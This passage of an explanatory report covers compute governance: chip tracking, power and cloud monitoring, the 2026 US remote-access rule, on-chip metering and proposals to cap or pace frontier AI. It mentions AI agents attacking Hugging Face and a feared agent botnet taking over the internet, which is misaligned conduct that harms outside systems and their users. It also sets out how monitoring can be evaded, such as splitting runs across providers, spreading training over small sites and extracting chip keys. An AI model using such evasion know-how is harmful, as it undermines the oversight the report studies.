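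| Method | Who must cooperate | What it exposes | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip sales records | Chipmakers, dealers, customs | Buyers and quantities | In use, with gaps |
| Location checks on chips | Chipmaker and owner | A rough position | Needs more secure chips |
| Satellite and infrared images | Nobody | Buildings and cooling | In use for large sites |
| Power records | Electricity company | Total consumption | Ready for rough detection |
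| Cloud records and customer checks | Cloud company | Identity and amount of use | Ready within one company, not across several |
| Inspections | Owner and host government | Potentially everything on site | Could start now |
| Whistleblowers | One employee | Whatever that person knows | Could start now |
| Devices that record a chip's work | Chipmaker and owner | Potentially code, data and weights | Mostly research |

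### Following the chips

Scher and Thiergart would put more effort into tracking chips than into searching for secret data centres. A government that counts chips as they leave the factory knows how many it has to find. A hidden building may escape notice, and engineers are getting better at running a single computation across several buildings.

Sales records show who bought a chip first, but not where a dealer sent it next. Comparing records from different places can expose gaps. For example, China recorded imports of servers from Malaysia that Malaysia didn't record as exports. According to The Vanguard USA (2026), Malaysia's trade minister said in November 2026 that data centres there would have to disclose their power use and their imports of GPUs, the type of chip that includes the H100. The two figures would be more useful together, because if a site imported 10,000 chips but used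 only enough electricity for 2,000, the rest would be idle or somewhere else.

Tracking has to be nearly complete to rule out a large secret project. Suppose the authorities lost track of 1% of the 20.2 million H100-equivalents sold through 2025. At 40% utilisation, the missing chips could perform about 7 × 10^26 FLOP in 100 days, more than the estimated training compute of Grok 4. But one owner would first have to collect them all, which would be hard to do secretly.

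A chip could also help to prove its location. Servers in several countries would each send it a message, and the chip would sign its reply with a secret key stored inside it. Light travels 300 kilometres in a millisecond, so a reply that arrives four milliseconds after the message was sent must come from within 600 kilometres of the server. Delays can make a chip seem farther away than it is, but not nearer. Nobody has to enter the building, and the owner reveals only a rough position.

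A location check fails if someone extracts the chip's key, because another computer near the server could then answer in place of a chip on a different continent. Scher and Thiergart think location checks probably need better protection against tampering than chips had when they wrote. This protection could be built into new chips or into a second processor fitted beside each old one.

### What is visible from outside

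Satellites can photograph data centres without anyone's permission, and Epoch AI already uses such images to estimate the capacity of large sites. Infrared images can provide further evidence, because almost all the electricity a computer uses becomes heat that the site must release.

Electricity companies meter every large customer, so their records can reveal a big consumer that hasn't declared a data centre. Small projects are much harder to notice. Training BLOOM, a language model from 2022, used about 3,600 kilowatt-hours a day, according to a figure Ansari cites. That is an average of 150 kilowatts, about a six-thousandth of the capacity of Colossus 2.

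Power records also can't show what a computer is working on. Climate simulations and financial models can use as much electricity as AI training, for just as long, and Ansari found no published study of how often a power-based detector would raise a false alarm. Swings in power demand during training might help identify it, but the batteries and filler calculations that protect the grid from these swings would also hide them from an observer.

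### What cloud companies know

A cloud company records which chips each customer rents, for how long and how they are connected for billing, so it can estimate a customer's compute without looking at any code or data. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim, whose proposal Ansari describes, want providers to keep a running total for each customer and set warnings at fractions of the legal threshold. For a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which takes about 69 million H100-hours to reach at 40% utilisation, a warning at the halfway point would come after about 35 million hours.

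Each cloud provider sees only the part of a project that runs on its own machines. A customer who divided the same work equally among four companies would use about 17 million hours at each and set off none of the warnings, unless the companies compared records. Cloud records also do not cover developers that train on their own machines, as Google and Meta can.

Providers can also check who their customers are. "Know your customer" rules, which began in banking, require a company to establish a customer's identity, owners and stated purpose. President Biden's 2023 order included a similar requirement for American cloud companies with foreign customers. Checking one customer is straightforward, but a rejected customer can try another provider, perhaps in a different country.

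A provider could detect when a customer is training AI by using a classifier, a program trained to recognise such work from power use, network traffic and how busy the chips are. Ansari reports that such classifiers have reached 95% accuracy on ten types of model. Even at that accuracy, most alerts may be false. For example, a provider might run 100,000 jobs a month, of which 1,000 are AI training. A classifier that is wrong 5% of the time in both directions would flag 950 of the training jobs and 4,950 of the others, so about five flags in six would be wrong. Checking only the largest jobs would remove many of these errors. A bigger problem is that nobody has systematically tested the classifiers on customers who try to disguise their work.

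### The American rule on remote access

American export controls stop Chinese companies from buying the most advanced chips, but many rented time on the same chips in other countries. On 16 November 2026 the United States released a rule to restrict this. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to send advanced chips to a foreign data centre if the sender knows that the site will supply a "significant volume" of computing power to certain companies. These are companies whose own or parent company's headquarters are in Macau or in any of 22 countries under American arms embargoes, including China, Russia and Iran.

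The rule sets the limit at 12,000,000 units of total processing performance (TPP), added up over all the chips a site makes available to such companies. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) gives the definition: twice the number of multiply-and-add steps a chip can perform per second, in trillions, times the number of bits in each number it works on. A multiply-and-add step counts as two operations, so TPP is simply trillions of operations per second times bits. For the H100 in 8-bit arithmetic:

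1,979 × 8 = 15,832 TPP

12,000,000 ÷ 15,832 ≈ 758 chips

The H100 works half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, so the result there is the same. With Nvidia's newer B300, 223 chips are enough to exceed the limit.

TPP measures hardware speed, whereas the laws on AI models are based on the total operations in a training run. At 40% utilisation, 758 H100s would take just over a year to reach the European threshold of 10^25 FLOP. A cluster of that size would draw only about one megawatt, including servers and cooling, which makes it too small to find from space, so the American government has to rely on paperwork.

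Chip sellers are responsible for much of that paperwork. A seller must obtain the data centre's records of its customer checks, including who owns or controls each customer. If the data centre doesn't provide enough information, the agency presumes that the seller knew about the forbidden use, unless the seller resolves the doubt before shipping. The limit applies to the combined capacity of data centres that share work over a network, so an operator can't avoid it by splitting the work among several buildings.

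The rule also covers chips already in place. A data centre that later begins supplying this much computing power to a restricted company needs a licence, and those already doing so had 90 days to obtain one. Sellers need a licence for almost any shipment of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, where the agency sees a high risk of smuggling. Recipients with American headquarters are exempt if the seller files monthly reports. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), the reports must list the parties and their parent companies, the destination, the product, its total processing performance, the quantity and the date.

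If companies comply, the United States will know much more about who uses its chips abroad, but still little about what those users run. The rule exempts access used only for "commercial recommender systems", such as those that suggest products in online shops. A company must file a notice to use this exemption, but the notice doesn't prove that the chips aren't also training a language model. The rule also doesn't cover computing power that a Chinese company rents from a site inside the United States, because those chips aren't exports.

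The agency's authority is also in some doubt. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the agency used to advise that export rules didn't cover providing computing capacity as a service, and it had asked Congress for a law on remote access. The agency now maintains that a 2023 rule already applied to data centres that mainly served such companies.

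### Inspectors and insiders

Inspectors could start work immediately if a government let them in. Scher and Thiergart describe inspectors who count the chips at each declared site and install cameras to make sure that none leave. They wouldn't have to examine every chip. Suppose an owner has declared 100,000 chips by serial number and secretly moved 1% of them elsewhere. If the inspectors pick 300 numbers at random and ask to see those chips, they have about a 95% chance of finding at least one missing:

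1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95

This only works if the inspectors choose the numbers and the owner has no time to bring chips back. It also doesn't show what the chips do. To learn that, inspectors need to see records, code or the model itself. The owner can limit access to all of these or, as OpenAI did after the attack on Hugging Face, reserve the right to remove information from the inspectors' report.

Employees may know things that no inspector would think to ask about. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective against a wide range of violations, including secret chip production, and note that they have strong precedents. A large secret project needs many people to stay quiet. If 200 employees know about it and each has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance of at least one report is 87%. If fear of prison cuts each person's chance to 0.1%, the chance of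 at least one report falls to 18%. These figures treat the employees' decisions as independent, but people who work together influence one another.

A whistleblower programme needs a safe place to report, protection from dismissal and a way to check accusations, since an employee can be mistaken or hold a grudge. It may become less useful as AI does more of the work in AI companies, because fewer people will know what the companies are doing.

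### What the chips are doing

Someone who knows where all the chips are could still miss a forbidden training run at a declared site. Scher and Thiergart suggest "compute accounting", in which the owner keeps a register of everything the chips have done and shows that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a violation. A site with 100,000 H100s has 240 million chip-hours available in 100 days. A run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 69 million of them, or 29%, so the owner would have to account for at least 71% of the total to rule one out. Ruling out a run of 10^25 FLOP would require accounting for more than 97%. Unexplained hours at different sites also add up, so several sites together might have enough for a violation even if each site's register looks acceptable.

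An entry in the register proves little by itself, but a monitor could test it by repeating part of the training. Developers save copies of a model during training, so the monitor could start from one saved copy, train it on the same data and check whether the result is close enough to the next copy. Repeating a small random sample takes little compute but requires the developer's code, data and weights. Both sides would also have to trust the computers that do the checking, which Scher and Thiergart call "a tall order" for rival governments.

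Limiting the connections between chips would reveal much less. Chips that train a model together exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer questions mostly send out text. Suppose 128 H100s run the model from the earlier example, with 10^11 weights, at ten copies per chip and 50 tokens a second. At four bytes per token, they output about a quarter of a megabyte per second. One full exchange of updates to the model's weights, at two bytes each, is 200 gigabytes. If the connection out of the group were only fast enough to carry the text, a single exchange would take about nine days.

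Scher and Thiergart consider this one of the most promising methods. It would probably need only small changes to existing technology and no access to code, although inspectors would have to make sure nobody added a cable. A limit used in practice would have to be looser, to allow for images and long documents, and training methods that exchange less data make the limit less effective.

The most ambitious proposals put the monitor on or beside the chip. Ansari describes three designs:

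- Existing counters. The H100 already counts its operations, memory use and traffic with other chips. Its makers included these counters for finding faults, so they offer little protection against an owner who tampers with them, but they might be good enough for domestic rules if owners cooperate.
- Built-in licence blocks. Small circuits spread across a new chip would stop it from working once it had used up its authorised amount of computation. Each needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 of them would take up about 0.5% of an H100's 80 billion.
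- A guarantee processor. A separate processor would sit with the AI chip in a sealed case and check everything that goes in or out. It could save samples of the chip's memory to compare with the declared work, and some versions would destroy the chip if anyone opened the case. Nobody has published how much this would slow the chip down.

Counting operations isn't enough to identify the work, since 10^24 FLOP of weather forecasting and 10^24 FLOP of training produce the same count. The guarantee processor could tell them apart, but only because it has access to much more information than a counter records.

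No design for secure metering was ready when Ansari wrote in April 2026. By one estimate in Ansari's review, leading chip firms would need 18 months to four years to develop the technology and another four years to get it into enough chips. If they began at the end of 2026, secure metering would become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Scher and Thiergart are more hopeful about one version of the guarantee processor, which they think engineers could design and test in under two years and then fit to existing chips. Ansari warns that the advantage of having so few advanced chip factories may not last much longer than this work would take.

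A related technique could show that a developer has submitted the right model for a safety test. Some Nvidia chips can run a program in a sealed mode that hides it from the machine's owner and produces proof of which code and weights it used. A tester could then confirm that the tested model is the one the company deploys, although this wouldn't make a poor test more informative. Scher and Thiergart expected simple versions of the technique soon, but doubted that existing chips could resist a determined government.

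### Small sites and overlapping checks

*Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, Machine Intelligence Research Institute, May 2026) found that a well-funded developer could spread a large training run over sites too small for any proposed registration rule to cover. This would weaken satellite and aerial monitoring most, because small sites look like ordinary buildings. It would affect chip tracking less, because the developer would still have to buy the chips.

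Rahman recommends chip tracking, support for whistleblowers and forensic accounting, which presumably means following payments for chips, buildings and electricity. He would also require owners to register any cluster that exceeds a set speed or a set amount of memory. Memory matters because it limits the size of the model a cluster can train, and two clusters with the same speed can have very different amounts of it.

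Rahman also cites a 2025 report by Baker and colleagues on how to verify compliance with rules that limit compute use, require audits of large training runs or ban certain kinds of work. Baker and colleagues argue for using several largely independent kinds of verification at once, some in the chips, some in separate devices and some that depend on people. If six fully independent methods each had an even chance of catching a violation, about one violation in 64 would escape them all. In practice the methods share weaknesses. An undeclared chip, for example, escapes the registers, the inspectors and the network limits, so an error in the original count of chips affects almost every later check.

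### What monitoring costs

Companies have good reason to keep their computing private. A competitor can use the size and timing of a training run to work out when the next model will arrive, and the code and weights are worth far more. A checking centre that held material from several developers would be an obvious target for spies. Even the American rule, which involves no inspection of code, may require data centres to ask how customers use their capacity and who the customers' own customers are. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *New US Export Controls Target Overseas Cloud Computing* (2026) warns that existing contracts may not entitle data centres to the answers.

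Ordinary users could lose privacy too. A device that can copy a chip's memory could copy people's conversations with a chatbot or a hospital's records. Engineers hope to build devices that report only whether the work matches the declaration, but the people under surveillance would have to trust both the design and the manufacture of these devices. Checks that apply only to very large customers avoid most of this problem, though Rahman's result gives governments a reason to monitor smaller ones.

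Monitoring also gives power to whoever runs it. If chips stop working without a fresh licence, the issuer can shut down a competitor, a critic or another country's data centres. Someone who stole the issuer's keys might be able to do the same. A head of state who planned to seize power with AI could use such a system to see who else had enough computing power to resist, and perhaps to switch that computing power off. Several organisations could share control of the keys so that none could misuse them alone, but renewing a licence would then require all of them to agree.

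A system that only detects violations concentrates less power than one that can also stop the chips. Ansari argues that the right standard is tamper evidence, as in nuclear inspections, where a broken seal alerts inspectors but doesn't prevent anyone from opening the container. A tamper-evident device is easier to build than one nobody can defeat. It also leaves the response to people, who have to agree that a violation took place and be willing to act.

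## Proposals to limit large compute projects

Inspectors can't find a violation until somebody has set a limit. Compute thresholds in current law mostly trigger tests and reports, and no government has capped the size of a training run. Proposals to go further run from a request for better tools to the threat of sabotage:

| Proposal | Trigger | Limit | Enforcer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter (July 2026) | None | None yet, only the tools to set one | None |
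| White House accord (September 2026) | Signing it | None on compute, but companies add controls and audits | The companies themselves |
| Amodei's outline for a law (November 2026) | A significantly more capable model | A 60- to 90-day wait before it can help build its successor, and power to block unsafe models | A government agency |
| Aguirre's caps (2025) | Training above 10^27 FLOP or running above 10^20 FLOP/s | Ban | National governments, partly through the chips |
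| Sanders and Casar's bill (September 2026) | AI that surpasses human intellect | Permanent ban, and a pause on advanced AI until federal rules exist | US government |
| Draft treaty (2025) | Training above 10^24 FLOP | Ban, with registration of clusters above 16 H100-equivalents | A coalition led by the US and China |
| Threatened sabotage (2025) | A rival's bid for dominance through AI | Whatever other states will tolerate | Rival states |

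### Voluntary pacing

In late July 2026, 1,134 employees of the leading AI companies, including chief executives and chief scientists, signed the open letter "Pacing the Frontier", according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*. Fortune (2026) reports that they wrote that the world lacks the tools to deliberately slow frontier AI development as a whole, and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for an immediate slowdown. The blogger thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, endorsed the request and took it as a sign that many employees expect automated AI research to accelerate soon and are terrified of the result.

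Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) explains why the employees turned to the government. Each company might prefer that all of them slow down, but the first to do so risks losing customers to the rest.

The White House accord of 29 September doesn't solve this problem. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business agreed to internal controls, audits and board oversight, all of it voluntary, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. On 3 December, company representatives met officials and set dates, which CNA (2026) lists:

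- By 31 December 2026, each company should form an internal team and hire an outside auditor to monitor model safety. It should also announce how it will make sure that models don't enter computer systems in unexpected ways.
- By 31 January 2027, it should have minimum standards for its internal controls. An independent committee of its board should also have met to review compliance.

These steps might catch some accidents, but a company could take all of them and still train a model of any size. The White House was considering whether to make the accord binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*.

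In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive argued for controlling how fast AI advances, because AI had begun to speed up its own development and OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face (Amodei, 2026). He feared that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable swarm of agents with similar faults could take over the entire internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

Amodei proposed three steps. First, each company would give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments because some of these agreements are legally difficult. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, and OpenAI followed. According to thezvi's *On Dario’s Second Pacing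 the Frontier Essay*, neither has given evaluators full employee-like access, partly because they want to protect trade secrets.

### A speed limit on self-improvement

Two months later, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a law that would make some of this compulsory. The law's most unusual element is a waiting period, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before a company could use a significantly more capable model to help build the next one. According to *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (The Straits Times, 2026), Anthropic has adopted its own 14-day wait and delayed the first stage of training its next model by at least six weeks.

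A wait of this kind has little effect while models take a long time to build, but a large one if AI makes the work much faster. Suppose a company builds each model with the help of the last:

| Time to build each model | No wait | 14-day wait | 90-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 models a year | 2.7 | 1.7 |
| 20 days | 18 models a year | 11 | 3.3 |

With a 90-day wait, the company could build at most about four such models a year. The calculation leaves out the work it could do with the older model while it waited, and the rule wouldn't limit how much better each model was than the last. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of them "significant". Andrew Yoon of CivAI, an AI safety nonprofit, called the proposed periods "too fast" and said nothing in the plan would stop progress from accelerating dramatically, according to Common Dreams'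 *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown* (2026).

Amodei also wants an agency to be able to block the training or use of models that don't meet its safety requirements. He prefers this to a cap on compute, according to Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile opinion column that summarises the plan. An agency that judged each model could leave a large but safe project alone. But Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI development, argue that nobody knows how to reliably determine what dangers a model will pose. They fear that companies would carry on as before, but with official approval. A cap on compute avoids this problem because nobody has to judge the model.

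### Caps on training and running

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, proposed caps on the computation used to train and run AI in *Keep the Future Human* (2025). He would ban training runs above 10^27 FLOP and AI systems that run faster than 10^20 FLOP/s. He aims to prevent systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy, while still allowing AI tools that lack at least one of the three. The United States and China would adopt the caps first, and governments would enforce them partly through security features in the chips.

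A machine that actually achieved 10^20 FLOP/s would take 10^7 seconds, or about four months, to reach the training cap. Training Grok 4 used about half the permitted compute. If training compute has kept growing fivefold a year, some developers have already exceeded the cap. A critic quoted by Hot Air puts the training compute of today's frontier models at about 10^27 FLOP.

The second cap, 10^20 FLOP/s, covers the speed at which people run a finished model, which the training thresholds in current law do not. The model in the earlier example needed 10^13 FLOP/s per copy, so the cap would still allow ten million copies. Regulators would also have to decide when copies in separate data centres count as one system. If they counted each data centre separately, a company could run ten million copies in each.

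In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which defines its target by capability. It would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause advanced AI development until comprehensive federal rules are in place. Developers can only test whether a model surpasses people after training it, so at first the bill would limit development mainly through the pause. Outside Congress, more than 50,000 people had signed a 2025 open letter from the Future of Life Institute in favour of a moratorium on superintelligence, according to the AI Safety Newsletter.

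### A treaty

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty by Aaron Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets the strictest numerical limits. It would ban training runs above 10^24 FLOP, about 1/500 of the estimated compute used to train Grok 4, and further training of an existing model above 10^23 FLOP. A training run on 100,000 H100s at 40% utilisation would reach the 10^24 limit in seven hours.

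Owners would have to register any cluster with more than 16 H100-equivalents. An unregistered cluster of 16 would need about five years to reach 10^24 FLOP. Reaching it in 100 days would take about 290 chips, so a developer evading the rule would have to link at least 19 unregistered clusters. The low threshold is meant to stop developers from spreading a large run over many small sites.

The treaty also bans some research, because better algorithms would weaken a limit on compute. The ban would be much harder to enforce than a rule about chips, since a researcher can work out an idea on paper. It would also give governments control over what scientists may study and publish.

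Scher and colleagues want people to be able to keep using current, safe AI applications. They believe the agreement would have been technically sufficient if governments had adopted it at the time of writing, but acknowledge that the political will didn't exist. A limit this far below existing models would have to last as long as the danger did, because the models' weights and the knowledge of how to train them would still exist.

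### Threats of sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang describe a limit that needs no treaty. If one state seemed close to dominating the others through AI, its rivals could sabotage the project. They might begin with spying, then secretly corrupt a training run, launch cyberattacks on the data centre or its power supply, and finally bomb the data centre. Knowing this, each state would hold back from seeking dominance. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the Cold War idea that nuclear powers don't attack each other because both sides would be destroyed.

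Data centres are vulnerable to attack by states. In March 2026, during Iran's war with the United States and Israel, Amazon said that drones had struck two of its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged another in Bahrain. The attacks disrupted service for ordinary cloud customers. Nobody has shown that they were meant to stop an AI project, so they are not evidence that the threat of damage would deter anyone.

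The computer worm Stuxnet, widely attributed to the United States and Israel, is an earlier case that is closer to the proposal. Around 2010, it destroyed roughly a thousand of the centrifuges Iran used to enrich uranium. Iran replaced them and continued enriching.

Sabotage might delay an AI project for even less time. A model with 500 billion weights takes up about a terabyte, which fits on a disk the size of a phone. Destroying a data centre would reduce the number of copies the owner could run, but it wouldn't destroy the model if the owner had kept a copy elsewhere.

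Deterrence also requires each side to know which actions would provoke an attack. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research might accelerate through better software, with no visible change to the building where it runs. A rival could attack too late, or attack an ordinary project by mistake and start a war. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose making the steps of escalation clear and building data centres away from cities, which would reduce deaths but not the chance of misjudgement.

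Wang has since become Meta's chief AI officer. In November 2026 he wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of AI a thousand times more capable than they are, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*.

### Why limit compute at all

The case for a cap needs three premises:

1. The danger grows with the amount of compute.
2. Large projects are few and visible enough to control.
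3. Delay gives people time for useful safety work.

The attack on Hugging Face partly supports the first premise, since it required very capable models, but a cap would have left the faulty tasks and weak isolation in place. Supporters of caps can answer that nobody knows how to remove every such fault and that weaker models would do less damage when one remained. Scher and Thiergart say that an ideal agreement might instead require international approval of a safety case for each project. They used training compute as a substitute because AI safety was too poorly understood.

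Large compute projects can be found today because five companies own most of the compute and satellites can see the largest sites. A ban would give developers a reason to split up their projects and hide them, and more efficient algorithms would make those projects smaller and harder to find. A limit can still be useful if it forces violators to work slowly and in secret.

Amodei's view of the third premise has changed. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute called for a six-month pause on training models more powerful than GPT-4. Amodei thinks this made little sense at the time, because the models couldn't deceive people or act coherently in the world. He compares a pause then to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He now believes researchers could learn so much from today's models that an extra year or two would greatly reduce the risk.

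The same objection could apply again, since today's models might be poor guides to the ones that matter. However, developers can find impossible tasks and repair faulty sandboxes without a theory of future minds, and such tasks and sandboxes both caused trouble in 2026. But companies might not use the time this way. If safety kept the small share of research compute that Anthropic has reported, they could spend most of a delay preparing the next training run. thezvi adds that Amodei promises to stop if Anthropic can't build AI safely but doesn't explain how he would find that out.

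### What happens when a cap ends

A cap on training doesn't stop companies from buying chips. Suppose the largest run uses 10^26 FLOP when a two-year cap begins, and that without the cap it would have grown fivefold a year:

| Time | No cap | Cap, and companies keep expanding | Cap, and companies' spending stays flat |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| After 1 year | 5 × 10^26 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
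| Last day of the cap | 2.5 × 10^27 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| First run after the cap | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.5 × 10^27 | 2.2 × 10^26 |

In the middle case, the largest run becomes 25 times bigger in one step, a jump called a compute overhang. If researchers also make algorithms three times as efficient each year, the next run will achieve as much as a run 225 times bigger than the previous largest would have with the old methods. The last column assumes that companies spend the same amount on chips each year and that chips improve 1.49-fold a year.

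The cap doesn't lead anyone to develop more advanced AI than they would have without it, but it means nobody trains the intermediate models, whose smaller failures might have warned people about larger ones. In 2023 OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, used a similar argument for developing advanced AI early, while there was less spare compute for a sudden advance. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that by September 2026 Altman agreed with Amodei on the need to pace frontier AI development.

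A regulator could avoid most of the jump in training compute at the end of a cap by raising the cap in stages. Two fivefold increases six months apart would still allow a 25-fold rise, but would leave time to test a model of intermediate size first. Stages only work if somebody controls how the cap ends, however. If a treaty collapsed in a crisis, every government that had kept its chips could start its largest possible run at once. Limiting the number of chips would make that jump smaller. It would also help during a cap that covered only training, because companies could use spare chips to run AI researchers in search of better algorithms.

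### Rivals who don't comply

A law that binds only American companies would help Chinese ones catch up. Hot Air quotes a claim that Kimi K3.1 Pro, a Chinese model released in November, scores 0.6 points below GPT-6 Astra on one index. It also predicts that no Chinese company will let Western auditors in. The score is weak evidence about who could lead, because following a competitor is easier than doing something first, and developers can train on another company's outputs.

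How long the leading country can wait without losing its lead depends on the size of that lead. A six-month wait would leave a country that is nine months ahead with a three-month lead, but would put one that is only three months ahead behind its rival. Estimates of the actual lead differ. The United States has far more AI compute than China, which suggests that a 90-day wait would threaten its lead less than the scores imply.

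Amodei would protect the American lead over China by restricting China's access to chips and chipmaking equipment, guarding models against theft and preventing unauthorised distillation. thezvi thinks the lead is larger than Amodei allows and that the United States has other ways to restrain China. These measures might let the United States limit its own projects without losing its lead, but they also make it harder to persuade China to accept a limit, because to the Chinese government they look like a plan to keep the United States ahead.

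### Benefits forgone

Amodei believes AI could cure most major diseases within 5 to 10 years. His father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, so he has a personal reason to care about delay. This is part of why he rejects a full pause.

Suppose AI would save ten million lives a year once it was good enough at medicine, so that a one-year delay would cost ten million lives. Counting only the eight billion people alive now, the delay would be worth it if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than

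10 million ÷ 8 billion = 0.125 percentage points

The figure of ten million is invented, and the calculation ignores every other benefit and harm. Even so, the required reduction in risk is small enough that the decision depends mainly on whether a delay reduces the risk at all. Limits also differ greatly in how much they would harm patients. A waiting period would hardly affect them, and hospitals could keep using existing models under most of these proposals. The treaty would harm patients much more, since it would prevent people from training new medical models above 10^24 FLOP for as long as it lasted.

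### Who grants the exemptions

Someone has to decide who is exempt from any limit. According to Hot Air, Amodei's waiting period would probably have narrow exceptions for safety and security work. But research that makes a model follow instructions more reliably also makes it a better product, so companies could describe much of their work as safety research. Officials who accepted one company's description and rejected another's would be helping to decide which company wins. A head of state could also exempt a military project while holding everyone else below the cap, and that exclusive access would make it easier to seize power.

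Companies that help write the rules have similar opportunities. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that a commercial race makes AI more dangerous but points out that Anthropic was winning that race when Amodei proposed to slow it. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, supports much of what Amodei wants. But he says the only federal bill Anthropic's lobbyists have promoted would have overridden some state laws and let the government block a model only if it posed an imminent danger of catastrophe. In his November essay, Amodei argued that federal law should be a minimum that states could exceed.

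A flat numerical cap leaves less room for favouritism than case-by-case approval, because a computation of 2 × 10^27 FLOP exceeds Aguirre's limit no matter who runs it. Caps gain this advantage by treating safe and dangerous projects alike. Publishing the reasons for decisions, allowing appeals and using several independent evaluators would make favouritism harder in an approval system, but would also slow the process.

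### The American and Chinese governments

According to VOA, President Trump said at a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026 that the United States rejects any "globalist regulation" that would control or stifle what his administration calls superintelligence. He also called the technology almost completely good, with some bad elements that people have to watch.

The Trump administration has nevertheless held back particular models. Export controls led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5 and Mythos 5 entirely for several weeks, according to Fortune, and OpenAI delayed the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found that it had similar capabilities. Stanton (2026) explains in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that Congress may go further after Democrats take control of both chambers in January. Trump could veto a bill, and overriding the veto would take a two-thirds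 vote in each chamber.

China's government speaks more favourably of international rules and in 2025 proposed a world organisation for cooperation on AI. Hot Air quotes a warning from the government's safety framework that AI is starting to accelerate its own improvement. But when Amodei called for a slowdown combined with chip controls, a foreign ministry spokesman complained of "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition".

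The US and Chinese governments discussed AI during trade talks in September, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) describes the exchanges as candid and constructive. Days later, they agreed to hold a regular dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House said the dialogue would meet by November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share good methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

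Trump and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said they agreed that people should always be involved in military decisions made with AI, and that AI shouldn't act autonomously in major military operations. China's state news agency quoted Xi as saying the two countries should work together to keep AI under human control, according to Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026). The military understanding is broader than the one Xi reached with President Biden in 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. However, neither side put the new understanding in a written statement after the talks.

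The incident channel could be useful soon. Hugging Face announced the July break-in four days before OpenAI realised that its own agents were responsible. If agents from an American company attacked a Chinese power station, Beijing might see the attack as an act of war, and a quick warning could prevent retaliation. An agreement to limit compute would require far more trust. Neither government has publicly offered to cap its training runs or let the other count its chips, and Bessent said after the summit that the United States would keep restricting sales of advanced chips to China.
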